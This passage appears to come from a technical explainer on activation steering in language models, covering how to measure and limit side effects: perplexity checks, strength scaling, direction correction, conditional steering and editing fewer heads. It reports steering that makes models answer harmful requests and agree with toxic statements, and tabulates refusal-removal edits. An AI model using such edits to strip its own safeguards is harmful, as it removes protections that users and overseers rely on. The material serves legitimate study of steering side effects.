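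People often check an edit by measuring perplexity, which is e raised to the average cross-entropy per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. They can run the steered model on ordinary text to see whether its predictions have got worse, or run the unsteered model on the steered model's replies to see whether those replies look unnatural.

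Ong and colleagues set their steering strengths by allowing perplexity to rise by at most 20% and requiring enough non-repeated content, since text that repeats itself can have low perplexity. Nearly all of the side effects in their matrix occurred within these limits, so an edit can pass a fluency check and still change 30 other behaviours.

Reporting only capability scores can also hide side effects. In *SteeringSafety*, edits that greatly changed the models' social behaviour barely affected their reasoning scores.

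Some rise in perplexity may be legitimate, as with cross-entropy on web text. The perplexity of replies to a counterfactual prompt is the expected level, and only perplexity above that level counts against the edit.

### Reducing the strength or correcting the direction

The easiest remedy is a weaker edit, but it mostly improves fluency. For small edits in the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed, the increase in cross-entropy on ordinary text grows with the square of the strength. An edit that raises perplexity by 5% would therefore raise it by about 22% at twice the strength. The behavioural effects in the cross-effect matrix instead grew roughly in proportion to strength, so halving the strength would halve both the side effects and the intended effect, leaving their ratio unchanged.

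Changing the direction can improve that ratio. **r** · W**v** predicts the side effect, so removing the component of **v** along Wᵀ**r**, the later probe mapped back to the edited layer, makes the predicted side effect zero. In the example with thoroughness and uncertainty, W is the identity, so Wᵀ**r** is (0.5, 1). Removing the component along it changes the thoroughness vector from (1, 0) to (0.8, −0.4). The thoroughness reading still rises by 1, but the uncertainty reading no longer changes.

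The two steering vectors are already orthogonal, so orthogonalizing them, a more obvious fix, would change nothing. Ong and colleagues cite earlier work on personality traits in which orthogonal vectors still interfered with each other.

The correction can make the edit less faithful to the counterfactual run. If thorough prompts shift activations by (1, 0), the corrected edit misses the counterfactual activation by 0.45. If thorough prompts also make the model disclose more uncertainty, removing that effect makes the behaviour less faithful too. The correction suits people who want to control one behaviour while keeping another fixed, but it would be a mistake in an experiment meant to reproduce a counterfactual run.

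Another safeguard, which takes less compute, is to reject edits that change the answers to ordinary requests. When choosing a direction, Siu and colleagues compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions for the first token of the reply to everyday instructions, using a KL divergence threshold of 0.1. Implicit bias and political views swung especially widely in runs without this check. The check needs no generated text or judge, but it still lets an even choice between two tokens shift to about 71% and 29%. It also covers only the first token, so it can miss changes that build up over later tokens.

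### Steering only when a condition holds

Conditional steering limits changes to other behaviour by applying the edit only to prompts that a test identifies as needing it. The test might check whether the activation's dot product with a "condition" vector passes a threshold. Varying the edit's strength from token to token does much the same within a single reply.

The benefit depends on how rarely the test selects prompts that don't need the edit. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts need the edit, and the test detects 9 of them but also wrongly selects 2% of the rest. The model then makes about 20 unnecessary edits, compared with 990 if it edited every prompt. The drawbacks are one missed prompt and the extra data needed to fit and check the condition.

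Steering only the prompts that meet a condition does not reduce side effects on those prompts. Siu and colleagues found that a conditional version of directional ablation cut Gemma's hallucinations by 54.5% on prompts with inconsistent source material. But they also found that conditional steering against the same broad type of hallucination made Llama answer some harmful requests, agree with toxic statements far more often and do worse on moral questions.

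The Llama result shows that a conditional edit isn't necessarily safe. When one changes other behaviour, it helps to first check how often its condition is met on each affected dataset. If the condition is rarely met, the few edited prompts must be changing drastically, but if it is often met, it isn't separating the prompts that need the edit from those that don't.

### Editing fewer places

Editing only the heads that carry the feature should also limit changes to other behaviour, because fewer later components then receive the change. Finding those heads requires patching or a gradient estimate of it, as in the name task, since a probe can't show which heads matter.

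In refusal experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a small share of the connections between components carried most of the edit's effect, which suggests that the other connections could be cut out without losing much of it. They didn't measure whether those other connections carried the side effects, which someone would need to know before cutting them out.

Evidence from whole replies is less encouraging. Ravfogel and colleagues tested honesty steering that acts only on attention outputs, and it still changed unrelated Wikipedia text. Siu and colleagues also compared two methods. One edits a single layer using Marshall and colleagues' formula with a reference point, and the other projects the direction out at every layer. The table gives the ratio of the intended effect to entanglement, so higher is better.

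| Goal and model | Reference-point edit, one layer | Projecting out, every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer harmful requests, Llama | 7.72 | 6.50 |
| Answer harmful requests, Qwen | 9.40 | 4.48 |
| Reduce bias, Gemma | 2.00 | 5.22 |
| Reduce bias, Llama | 4.08 | 5.46 |
| Reduce bias, Qwen | 2.09 | 6.76 |

The one-layer edit had the better ratio for harmful requests, but editing every layer had the better ratio for bias in all three models. The two edits also use different operations, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of editing fewer places. The bias ratios come from small effects, because the models had little measured bias to remove. A fair test would apply the same operation to the selected heads and to the whole layer, adjust the strengths until the intended effects were equal, and compare all other behaviour with a prompted run.
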